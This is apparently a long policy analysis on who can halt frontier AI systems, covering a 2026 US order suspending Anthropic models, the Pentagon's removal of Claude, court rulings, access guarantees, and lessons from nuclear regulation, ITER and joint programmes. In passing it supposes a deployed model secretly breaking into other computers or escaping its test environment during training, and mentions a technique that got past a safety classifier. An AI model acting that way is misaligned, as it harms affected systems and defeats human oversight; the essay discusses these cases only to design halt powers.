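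If so, the directive did little to reduce the danger. But Anthropic was testing its own product, with a great deal of money at stake. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The directive may have been a wrongful halt, which becomes more likely when one party can act alone.

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was back for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, as a fallback.

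On the evening of the shutdown, Anthropic publicly called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the company and the government then talked regularly until the controls ended. Anthropic's account of those weeks doesn't mention pressure from customers or foreign governments.

Parts of the US National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, also lost access to Mythos 5, according to two anonymous sources cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency may still have been able to use earlier versions. Losing access would have given it a reason to want the model back, though the sources did not say that it lobbied for this.

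The episode shows that one government can switch off a leading system within hours if it has legal power over the developer and the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. But this was close to the easiest case. Although Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, those users had only three days to build anything on it and could go back to the models they had used the week before.

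The directive restricted access, and it became a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. Developers now have a reason to make sure they can. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. With such controls, a similar order would cut off only foreigners. Giving the order would then do the American government much less harm, and its allies would have less chance of seeing it quickly reversed.

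### What allies could conclude

Buying from a second American company would not protect an allied government from this kind of order. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. A French ministry that named OpenAI's model as its fallback for Anthropic's would therefore still depend on decisions made in Washington.

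The order in which access returned was not reassuring either. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On the day the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating over access for its international Glasswing partners, which used the model to defend their networks. Defense One reports that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, was warning at the time that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and defence against them.

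Von der Leyen complained about American and Chinese restrictions six months later, and Leicht also discusses the Fable shutdown in his sketch of a joint project. These reactions fit the idea that the order made allies want systems that no single government could switch off, but that wish was older. Abecassis and colleagues had already built their Blueprint of November 2025 around the fear that one government could cut off access. The shutdown probably strengthened a case that European governments were already considering, and it gave their ministers a concrete example to use.

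### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

When Fable came back online, Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described relations between Anthropic and the administration as a "fragile truce". The two had been in conflict since February over the Pentagon's use of Claude. That conflict is a better test of dependence, because by then the armed forces had built Claude into their work.

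The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase out existing systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Governments usually apply that label to companies from hostile countries. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later limited this to their defence work.

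The Pentagon had very few substitutes ready. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work until shortly before the dispute. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's research and engineering, said that its leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised how much they relied on one supplier.

A memo of 6 March gave military units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. CBS News reports that only the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, who wrote the memo, could grant exemptions. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) adds that she would consider them only for critical national security work with no viable alternative, and that each request needed a plan for reducing the risk. In effect,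 the Pentagon was listing the critical uses after it had decided to remove the model.

The deadline moved from 27 August in Hegseth's announcement to 2 September in the memo. It moved again, to 29 September, when Davies issued a nearly identical memo on 2 April and restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense found that the Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own one-page order. Its research laboratory formally notified contractors on 9 July, 98 days into the 180, though it had told some of them earlier.

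The technical work was slow as well. A source close to Palantir, the company that runs the Pentagon's Maven intelligence platform, told Scientific American that installing a different model is simple but rebuilding everything around the old one takes much longer. Maven contained many prompts and workflows that people had built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and a source in a report carried by WDEZ said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Some Pentagon staff were also deliberately slow to replace Claude, despite a direct order from the top of the military hierarchy.

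Meanwhile, parts of the government began using newer Anthropic models. In April the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even though the agency is part of the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. Axios also reported that the military was expanding its use of Anthropic's tools while government lawyers argued in court that the tools endangered national security.

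On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that everything in Maven had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026) also quotes him as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company supplied it (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). After an appeals court ruled in the Pentagon's favour on 25 September, a spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*).

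Several people gave the BBC a different account, which TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* relays in Polish. They said the Pentagon was still using Claude for intelligence work in the week before it confirmed the end, Claude had supported operations against Iran, and staff had used Anthropic's tools throughout the dispute. They also described Claude as part of Maven, which is hard to reconcile with Michael's statement that Maven had switched months before. The 10% of classified work that had yet to move may explain some of the disagreement.

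Removal therefore took about seven months, even though a single government gave the order and three large AI companies were eager to replace Anthropic. It could probably have gone faster in an emergency. The Pentagon had a contract dispute with its supplier and no evidence that Claude was about to do something dangerous, so it had time to spend weeks on memos. However, Claude kept working throughout. If Anthropic had switched it off in March with as little notice as Fable's users got in June, the armed forces would have lost it during a war that had begun the day after Hegseth's announcement.

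Michael insists the change went well and says Maven's users prefer the newer versions of ChatGPT. He is not a neutral judge, but his claim suggests that dependence can fade quickly once good substitutes are available. A joint programme might not have any. If its members replace American models with their own, they will fall out of practice with the most obvious fallback.

### The court rulings

The Pentagon issued two designations against Anthropic under different laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech and struck down one designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

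The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block military work it considered authorised. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but thought its actions mattered rather than its motives. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

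The ruling lets the Pentagon keep excluding Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but it doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

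The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic resembles the allies' objection to the United States. The Pentagon said in a statement in Fortune (2026) that the military would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". Any defence ministry that came to rely on a joint system could object in the same way to a halt authority, meaning a person or body entitled to order the system to stop. The ministry would probably want a promise that nobody could cut off its access.

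### Access guarantees and shutdown powers

Abecassis and colleagues offer members that promise in their Blueprint. They argue that defence planning and critical infrastructure should not rely on systems whose owners can legally withdraw them. They add that governments have a particular reason to worry, because citizens can't opt out of their tax office or public hospital the way a private firm can change suppliers.

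The Blueprint also argues, in a note about spreading the technology more widely, that members' differing interests would make "blanket withholding harder to sustain". On this argument, a single country can keep a powerful model to itself, but a group of countries would find it difficult to agree to do so. A safety halt is also a decision to withhold a model from everyone, so the same differences would make it harder to sustain, although the note does not discuss safety halts and the Blueprint proposes no procedure for one.

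There is a good case for the guarantee of access. A government that can lose its AI system during a trade dispute will feel pressure to give way, even without an explicit threat. Members who trust the guarantee also have less reason to demand their own copies of the weights, and those copies would make a complete shutdown far more difficult. The Blueprint does not specify whether members would receive licensed models, use a central service or see the models released openly. A central service is the easiest of these to halt, but members would probably accept it only with firm promises about access.

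But an unconditional guarantee of access could do serious harm in an emergency. Suppose testers find on a Friday evening that a deployed model is secretly breaking into other computers. If the founding agreement promises uninterrupted access, every member with a critical use can claim that a halt would breach the agreement, and the managers may spend the weekend asking lawyers whether they could be liable for halting the model. The members with the weakest fallbacks would object most strongly, with a legal argument and public sympathy to support them.

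Both sides can have most of what they want if the agreement promises equal treatment instead of uninterrupted service. For example, it could say:

> Every member, including the host, may use each deployed model on the same terms. No member shall lose access because of a political or commercial dispute. The halt authority may suspend a model for all members at once if it finds a serious safety risk, and doing so does not breach this guarantee.

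Under this wording, the United States could not have ordered a joint programme to cut off foreigners while Americans kept their access. Restoring Mythos 5 to American organisations first would also have breached it. Switching the model off for everyone on the evening of 12 June would have been allowed if the halt authority had found a serious risk.

A halt that treats all members equally can still harm some more than others. A country with its own strong AI company could support a halt knowing that its rivals would suffer more. The agreement could make this kind of abuse harder by requiring the halt authority to show all members its evidence within a few days and to renew the suspension regularly. Requiring the evidence before the halt would protect better against coercion, but it would bring back the delay that makes an unconditional guarantee dangerous.

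Sometimes the danger comes from one user, such as a laboratory that has tried to steal the weights. The programme should be able to suspend that laboratory without punishing its whole country or stopping the model for everyone else. The right response is less clear if the country's government ordered the theft. Cutting off only that government would be reasonable, but other governments could then use an accusation of theft as a pretext for the political exclusion that the guarantee is meant to prevent. An independent panel should probably decide whether the accusation is true.

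Members will also ask for exemptions that keep hospitals or air defences running during a halt. These should depend on the use, not the user's nationality. The list of critical uses and the timed trials would show which requests are justified. An exemption may be safe if the problem is that criminals can misuse the model, because a hospital's staff are unlikely to misuse it. If the model has begun attacking other systems, no exemption is safe, so those users need a fallback whatever the agreement says.

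As with the off switches, no wording can bind a host government determined to cut its partners off. Members could protect themselves by keeping a complete copy of the previous model at home and leaving the newest one under central control. They would then have a model to use if the host cut them off, and the programme could still halt its most capable system. But an older model can be dangerous too, and the programme can't be sure of switching it off once members have their own copies.

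## Keeping oversight independent when governments own the developer

In a joint programme, the governments that own the system would normally also appoint and pay the members of a halt authority and give them access to the evidence. When the American government cut off Fable 5, it lost no investment of its own, and no official had to explain why a public project had failed. If a government had spent €10 billion on the model, its regulators would have known that cutting it off would lose that investment and leave officials to explain the failure.

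Government ownership of the developer can weaken oversight even when regulators are honest. The ministry that sets their budget may be counting on the programme to succeed, and the minister who receives their warnings may have announced it. When a safety test is ambiguous, everyone involved has a reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to run the United States' nuclear programme, including its weapons plants. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors and gave the commission two jobs, which it held for twenty years: encouraging the new industry and protecting the public from it.

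The commission handled bad news as a promoter of nuclear power would. In 1957 it published a study estimating that a major reactor accident could kill 3,400 people. Companies were soon planning much larger reactors, so in 1964 the commission asked for an update, which raised the worst case to about 45,000 deaths. Both estimates assumed that the safety barriers failed, so they were not forecasts, but the commission withheld the updated figures from the public until 1973.

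At the US Atomic Energy Commission, the division that developed new reactors also controlled much of the money for safety research. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model of a reactor, and most of the cooling water escaped before it reached the core. The regulatory staff wanted more research on emergency cooling, but the division's priority was a new type of reactor. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted its standards for emergency cooling.

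Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and another agency, soon absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research, promotion and weapons. The NRC had its own budget and research office, and its leaders no longer had to make nuclear power succeed. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to close because engineers had used a faulty method to calculate whether their pipes would survive an earthquake. We can't be sure that the old commission would have acted differently.

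Two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the old promotional attitude survived at the NRC. Congress could give the regulator new leaders and a new budget in a few months, but most of its first employees had come from the body it replaced, and their habits took longer to change.

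The split also left out most of the government's own sites. The Department of Energy went on running the weapons plants and overseeing their safety. In 1988 Congress created an outside board to watch over them, but the board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary may reject. A joint AI programme would be more like those plants than like a private power station, so creating a separate regulator would achieve little unless the law let it give orders to a government project.

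### The case for trusting the partners

Joint ownership might solve part of this problem, because each owner has reasons to watch the others. MacAskill argues in his Forethought note that every country in a coalition would fear losing power to the rest, and so would demand checks and balances before joining. He adds that few leaders of democracies want to become dictators. One who does could end up controlling a national project, but the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to have that ambition.

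In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) makes the case for an American-led partnership of allied governments and AI companies. He contrasts it with the Manhattan Project, which was so secret that the vice-president didn't know about it. A joint project would have to tell its members when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much computing power it would use. Its leaders would also have to persuade the members that the run was safe enough, which would require evidence that a single chain of command might never request.

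Belfield also thinks such a project would be well ahead of its rivals, because the allies control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. That lead would give its developers more time for testing. MacAskill bases his case for a monopoly on the same benefit.

Belfield also wants overseers other than the partners. National regulators would receive advance notice of large training runs and eventually have the power to approve them. They could also block a model's release if independent tests failed to show it was acceptably safe. An international agency would check that the national regulators met common standards. This would separate the regulator from the developer, as Congress did in 1974, but without the twenty-year delay.

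Belfield compares the joint project with a private one and a purely American one. He ranks it first for safety, legitimacy, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement, but it is fair to compare the options, because a joint programme with imperfect oversight could still be safer than companies racing each other or a secret national project.

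### What the partners need

The argument about time holds only if the project keeps its lead. MacAskill himself warns that an international project would be more bureaucratic and could fall behind. Suppose it starts six months ahead of its closest rival, but joint decisions slow its work by 20%. It would lose 0.2 months of its lead every month, leaving 1.2 months after two years. A three-month pause would then let the rival overtake it. Extra money might prevent this, and MacAskill wants the project to pay for training runs three or ten times larger than anyone else's. A European laboratory that starts behind the American companies would have no lead to use for a pause.

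Partners also need to see the evidence for themselves. Suppose a model has a hidden flaw, and each of nine partners has its own inspectors with a 30% chance of finding it. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96%. If all nine governments instead rely on the same report from the developer's own testers, who also have a 30% chance of finding it, the chance stays at 30%.

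Belfield's prediction is closer to the second case. He expects the United States to inform and consult its allies but to make the decisions itself. The main data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. He recognises that secrecy can lead governments to make mistakes, as it did during the Cold War, when American officials believed the Soviet Union had far more bombers and missiles than it did. His remedies include open debate inside the project, protection for whistleblowers, and oversight by Congress and the courts. A Japanese or Dutch minister would have to trust American institutions to apply most of these remedies.

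Even well-informed partners may watch each other more closely than they watch for safety flaws. If one government could use the model to spy on the other eight, those eight would have a strong reason to find out. But if a test found a safety flaw that would delay the model by a year, all nine would have a reason to hope that the test was wrong. Mutual suspicion therefore protects better against one partner seizing the system, which is MacAskill's main concern, than against an accident.

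Separate regulators would help with accidents, but the later stages of Belfield's proposal could weaken them. At first, regulators could deny advanced chips to any developer that refused oversight. But if the joint project went well, other frontier projects might merge into it, and chipmakers might sell mainly or only to it. A regulator that then withheld chips would be stopping its own government's only frontier project, and it would have no other developer to compare that project with. Belfield's proposed international agency would both check safety and promote AI research and access. The conflict between these roles would be milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's as long as the agency owned no models.

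### Immunity and the ITER exception

Governments often build joint projects as international organisations, which national courts usually can't judge and national police can't enter without permission. This immunity prevents the host country from using its courts to control a shared project, but it can leave people outside the organisation with no remedy. In 2010 United Nations peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where nearly 10,000 people died. An American appeals court ruled in 2016 that the victims could not sue the UN. An AI laboratory with the same protection could turn away safety inspectors and ignore a court order to stop.

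The founders of ITER, the fusion project in southern France, made an exception for safety. ITER has seven members: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Article 14 of their agreement requires ITER to obey French law on matters including nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, health and the environment. ITER's *Rules and regulations* attributes this to the nuclear nature of the work. According to slides by ITER (2020), France also had a law setting out the duties of such a facility before the organisation existed.

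Several other articles support the exception. The agreement's text, attached to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), makes the director-general responsible for safety and for obeying these laws. Staff may not take instructions from any government, but this rule doesn't override Article 14. Any decision by the members' governing council related to the article requires Euratom's agreement, so the other six members can't outvote Europe on it.

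Waiving ITER's immunity requires a unanimous vote of its council. If applying safety law had depended on a waiver, any member could have blocked it during a dispute. The founders avoided this by agreeing to follow French safety law before they built anything.

### How the French regulator stopped the assembly

In November 2013 the French nuclear safety authority, ASN, set a "hold point" for ITER's tokamak, the ring-shaped machine meant to house the fusion reactions. This meant ITER could not begin assembling the machine without ASN's consent. The critical step was welding together the first two sections of the machine's steel vessel, which World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* describes as irreversible.

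ITER applied for permission on 1 February 2021. ASN refused in a letter of 25 January 2022, and many of the problems it described were connected. ITER had not finished designing the radiation shields, and heavier shields would add weight to the concrete slab under the machine. ASN had let ITER pour that slab in 2014 on condition that it check the loads before installing the equipment. But ITER's model of the building left out recent weight changes and damage that engineers had already found, including places where the slab had come away from its earthquake bearings.

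ASN (2022) also wrote that ITER expected more neutrons than the design allowed for, and had not shown that it could keep workers' radiation exposure within the rules. The first two vessel sections were not exactly the right shape, so the planned welding might not work. ASN told ITER to submit a finished design and a new safety file, and suggested a thorough review with help from outside experts first. In the meantime, it urged ITER not to do anything to those sections that would be hard to reverse.

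ITER's *Tokamak assembly hold point* calls such technical questions a normal part of licensing, especially for the first machine of its kind. In May 2022 ITER lowered the first module, weighing about 1,200 tonnes, into the assembly pit but did not weld it to another module. ITER planned to repair the vessel section in the pit, but engineers then found defects in the piping of the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the machine's very cold magnets. World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* quotes ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, as saying there was no choice but to remove the module.

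ITER removed the module in 2023 and later concluded that welding the sections in place would be too difficult. In 2024 its management proposed starting research operations in 2034, about nine years after the previous target for first switching on the machine. The regulator caused only part of that delay, because ITER would have had to repair the components anyway. If ITER had welded the sections together in early 2022, it would probably have had to cut them apart again.

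This is good evidence that a national regulator can stop an international project when the founding agreement allows it. France, the host country, had a stake in ITER because it benefits from the project's jobs and contracts, and Europe pays the largest share of the cost. But ASN was legally independent of ministers, and it could ask a separate institute of nuclear experts to check ITER's calculations. In 2025 the government merged the two bodies, which critics feared would make the experts less independent.

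An AI programme would be harder to regulate in this way. France had decades of experience with nuclear safety and detailed laws governing it, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, can test models but has no legal power to stop a developer from training one. ASN also took almost a year to answer ITER's application, longer than many frontier training runs last. The delay did comparatively little harm because ITER had no users to cut off and no rival about to finish first.

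Hold points should still transfer fairly well to AI, because AI development also has steps that developers can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights. The regulator needs to review the model before such a step and have the power to block it.

### How far EU law reaches a joint laboratory

The European Future AI Initiative would not have ITER's problem with immunity, because its founders want the laboratory to be a European company, which would be subject to national courts. But the most obvious law for restraining it, the EU AI Act of 2024, does not cover models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, or most research and testing before a model reaches the market. It also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them.

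Whether the Act applied to the laboratory's systems could therefore change with how they were used. The Act would cover a version that the laboratory sold to hospitals, but not an experimental model that only its researchers used or a version that only defence ministries used. If a police force began using the military version for ordinary policing, the Act would apply to that use.

Free releases are a less clear case. Giving a model away can count as putting it on the market, but only if the developer does so as part of a commercial activity. A non-profit laboratory could argue that its releases aren't commercial. A regulator would probably reply that businesses will use the model and that companies helped to pay for it, and a court might have to decide.

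If the Act does apply, its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb for the computing needed to train a model is

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters in use at each step and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The model that the Commission's Grand Challenge asked for has more than 400 billion parameters. If it used all of them at every step, it would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, and developers now often train on several times as many. A design that used only a tenth of its parameters at each step would need about 42 trillion.

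The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can require changes to the model, or order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Formally, this lets the Commission stop a joint laboratory from supplying a dangerous model.

But the Commission also co-founded the European initiative and picked the winner of the Grand Challenge. It would have to decide whether to withdraw a model it had promoted as proof of Europe's independence. The officials who enforce the Act may well do their job properly, but they work for the same institution as those who promote European AI. Fining a government-owned laboratory would not help much, because it mostly moves public money from one account to another.

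The Act also has its effect mainly after a developer supplies a model to others. A model that could break out of its test environment might do so earlier, during training, and Belfield's proposal for approving training runs in advance would address that danger more directly.

### Foreign investors and the price of a halt

One way to keep the regulator separate is for governments not to own the developer. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20% each. Investors' voting power could be separate from their share of the profits. In one example, some shares carry one vote, others ten and others a thousand, and only citizens of countries that accept common safety rules may buy the shares with more votes.

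Bostrom wants to make it as difficult and expensive as possible for the host government to seize the company. The government would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it. Some of the data centres would be in other countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort if the host broke its promises. Powerful investors around the world would also have a personal interest in defending the company's property rights.

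The host would keep its power to regulate. In Bostrom's American version, the government could ban an unsafe product or stop the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. This preserves the separation that the Atomic Energy Commission lacked. But Bostrom also suggests that the host could help the company by buying some of its shares, which would give the regulating government a reason to protect their value.

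It may also be hard to tell a safety halt from a seizure. If the host government permanently stops the company's main product, investors could lose as much as if it had taken their shares. They would probably argue that the promise not to seize the company entitles them to compensation. The government might delay a necessary halt because it couldn't tell how much it would owe.

Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations is the closest large precedent. In 2010 the government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima disaster the following March, it reversed that decision, kept eight reactors shut and set closing dates for the rest. Vattenfall, a company wholly owned by the Swedish state, demanded €4.7 billion before an international investment tribunal. Vattenfall and other power companies also challenged the closures in Germany's constitutional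 court.

In 2016 the court ruled that Germany could end nuclear power on safety grounds, but had to compensate the companies for investments they had made in reliance on the 2010 extension. It also had to compensate some of them for electricity allowances, granted by an earlier law, that they could no longer use. The companies dropped their claims in a 2021 settlement of about €2.43 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million.

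The closed reactors stayed closed during the ten-year dispute, so the claims did not prevent the halt. The final bill was about €29 per German resident, and Vattenfall received less than a third of what it had sought from the tribunal. The case also shows that a government that makes a safety decision can end up compensating another government's company for it. The host of a joint AI programme could face such claims from its partners.

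Compensation for an AI company could be far larger, depending on what the host had promised. Suppose investors have put €200 billion into a company that the stock market values at €1 trillion, foreigners own 60% of the shares, and a permanent halt makes the company worthless. The host would owe the foreign investors €600 billion if it must repay the market value of their shares before the halt, or €120 billion if it must repay only their share of the money invested. It might owe nothing if the investors had agreed from the start that a genuine safety halt would not entitle them to compensation.

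Investors would accept the last of these terms only if they paid less for their shares or got an independent check that safety was the real reason. Either seems better than what happened in Germany, where the government made a generous promise, broke it within months and took a decade to establish what it owed.

### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting led by French President Emmanuel Macron. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway among the signatories. Ten companies signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Domyn, which leads the consortium that won the Commission's Grand Challenge, also signed.

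According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their advanced models, to disclose known risks and to create ways to interrupt the models. The signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public collection and to improve warnings about serious incidents. Governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clarification of who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

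BetaKit reports a stronger version of the shutdown promise, in which the companies committed to shutting down systems that go wrong to stop the damage from spreading. This version commits them to using an off switch, rather than only having one. It would still leave the companies a lot of discretion unless somebody else could decide that a system had gone wrong.

No court or regulator enforces the call. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. Britain, Japan and the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but none of the three countries signed. Google, Meta and the Chinese government had not signed either. The EU, which can enforce its own AI Act, had no official representative among the participants, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

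The call still went further than a September statement in which 22 political leaders asked developers to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that those leaders also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance. The statement wasn't binding either, but in November some of the companies made promises of their own.

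Public promises can have some effect without penalties. Customers, investors and employees can hold a company to its word, and a government can write the same promise into a law or a contract. These pressures would be weaker for a government laboratory that had no customers to lose and whose owners wrote the rules. Finland, France and the Netherlands signed the call and also helped to launch the European Future AI Initiative. They could show that they take the call seriously by having their own laboratory sign it too.

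## Testing the claim against joint programmes that survived and that were stopped

Vetoes, exit payments, suppliers and users can all make a joint programme hard to stop, and the most famous joint programmes did last. Concorde went into service, the Eurofighter still flies, and crews have lived on the International Space Station since 2000. But people write very little about the joint programmes that governments dropped after two years. To judge how strong lock-in usually is, we also need to know how many joint programmes ended early and whether national ones did so more often.

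### What a fair test needs

A fair test would compare joint and national programmes of the same kind, with similar costs and at a similar stage, and count how many governments cancelled in each group. Stage is easy to overlook, but governments often cancel design studies and rarely cancel finished machines, so comparing joint studies with national prototypes would mostly measure the effect of stage.

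The count also has to start at the same point for national and joint projects. Suppose governments consider 100 of each and abandon 40 of each. A ministry can start a national project with one line in its budget, so all 40 national failures leave a record. Of the 40 joint failures, 30 happen during negotiations, before anyone signs. A historian who counts joint projects only after they are signed would find that governments cancelled 10 out of 70, or 14%, compared with 40% of the national ones. Joint projects would look far more durable, even though the same number failed.

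Partners don't join at random either. A foreign government may prefer projects that already look safe from cancellation, and those projects might have survived without partners. Or a government may bring in partners because its parliament is about to cut the project's funding, which would make joint projects look more fragile than they are.

Even a careful researcher would run out of cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two cancellation rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of programmes needed in each group is roughly

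(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Even if governments cancelled 30% of national programmes and only 15% of joint ones, a large difference, the researcher would need about 118 of each to detect it. Finding 118 large joint technology programmes with good records would be hard, and matching each one with a similar national programme would be harder.

### What researchers have measured

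The main studies of joint aerospace programmes look at time, cost and benefits, but none directly measures cancellation rates. *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014) comes closest to a statistical test. It examines the common belief that projects become inefficient once more than two countries take part, using development time as the measure of efficiency. Hartley and Braddon ran a regression on a limited sample and compared Airbus with Boeing, and found no evidence that extra partners made development take longer.

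That result is weak evidence against the idea that joint decisions must slow an AI project down. Hartley and Braddon admit that data problems made their hypothesis difficult to test, and a small sample can easily miss a real effect. Their measure also leaves out cancelled projects, because an aircraft that never entered service has no completed development time.

RAND, an American research institute that advises the Pentagon, has studied coproduction, in which several countries manufacture an aircraft that usually has a finished design. Its report *Cost and Schedule Implications of Multinational Coproduction* (Rich, Stanley and colleagues, 1984) drew on many American and European programmes, both national and multinational. It concluded that coproduction is delicate and complex but can bring a range of advantages if the partners structure it properly. In one of the cases, the F-16 fighter,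 four European countries joined only after a prototype had flown. Such projects have already survived the years in which governments most often give up, so they are little help in judging how partners affect a programme that is still developing its product.

*Pros and Cons of International Weapons Procurement Collaboration*, a later RAND overview by Lorell and Lowell, uses 20 years of RAND's aerospace case studies to build a simple framework for judging the historical record. Lorell and Lowell believe the lessons apply to other military equipment too. That may be right, but researchers choose case studies because they are interesting or important, so a collection of them can't provide a cancellation rate.

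*International armaments collaboration and the limits of reform* (DeVore, 2014) examines five European combat aircraft projects to see whether collaboration delivers the benefits often claimed for it. Five cases can be studied closely, but they provide almost no information about how often joint projects are cancelled. If governments had cancelled one project in a sample of five, the 95% confidence interval for the true cancellation rate would run from under 1% to about 72%. DeVore also cites an estimate that joint weapons take up a fifth of European procurement budgets, so researchers could probably assemble a larger sample.

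Broniatowski, Faith and Sabathier (2006) argue in *The case for managed international cooperation in space exploration* that international partners protect a space programme from cancellation. A government that cancels a joint programme loses diplomatic goodwill and a reputation for keeping its promises, so it will continue as long as those losses exceed the cost of continuing. These losses are another part of *L* in the earlier calculation of whether to leave. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the losses are, and a government that thinks its partners will forgive it can still cancel.

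### The Space Station and the Super Collider

On 23 June 1993 the US House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against ending the Space Station. The next day it voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator being built in an 87-kilometre ring beneath Texas. The Senate tried to save the collider, as it had the year before, but the House insisted on ending it, and Congress cancelled the project that October after spending about $2 billion.

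At least 65 members who voted to end the collider had not voted to end the station the day before. The station's foreign partners are one obvious explanation. The Baker Institute's *International Cooperation & Space Exploration* recounts that Canada, Japan and the European Space Agency (ESA) had taken part in the station from the beginning. They had promised about $8 billion of equipment. The collider's managers had counted on $1.7 billion from abroad, but Japan never agreed to contribute and India pledged only $50 million. Japanese officials had little reason to invest in a project that Congress might cancel, so the collider lacked partners partly because of its own troubles.

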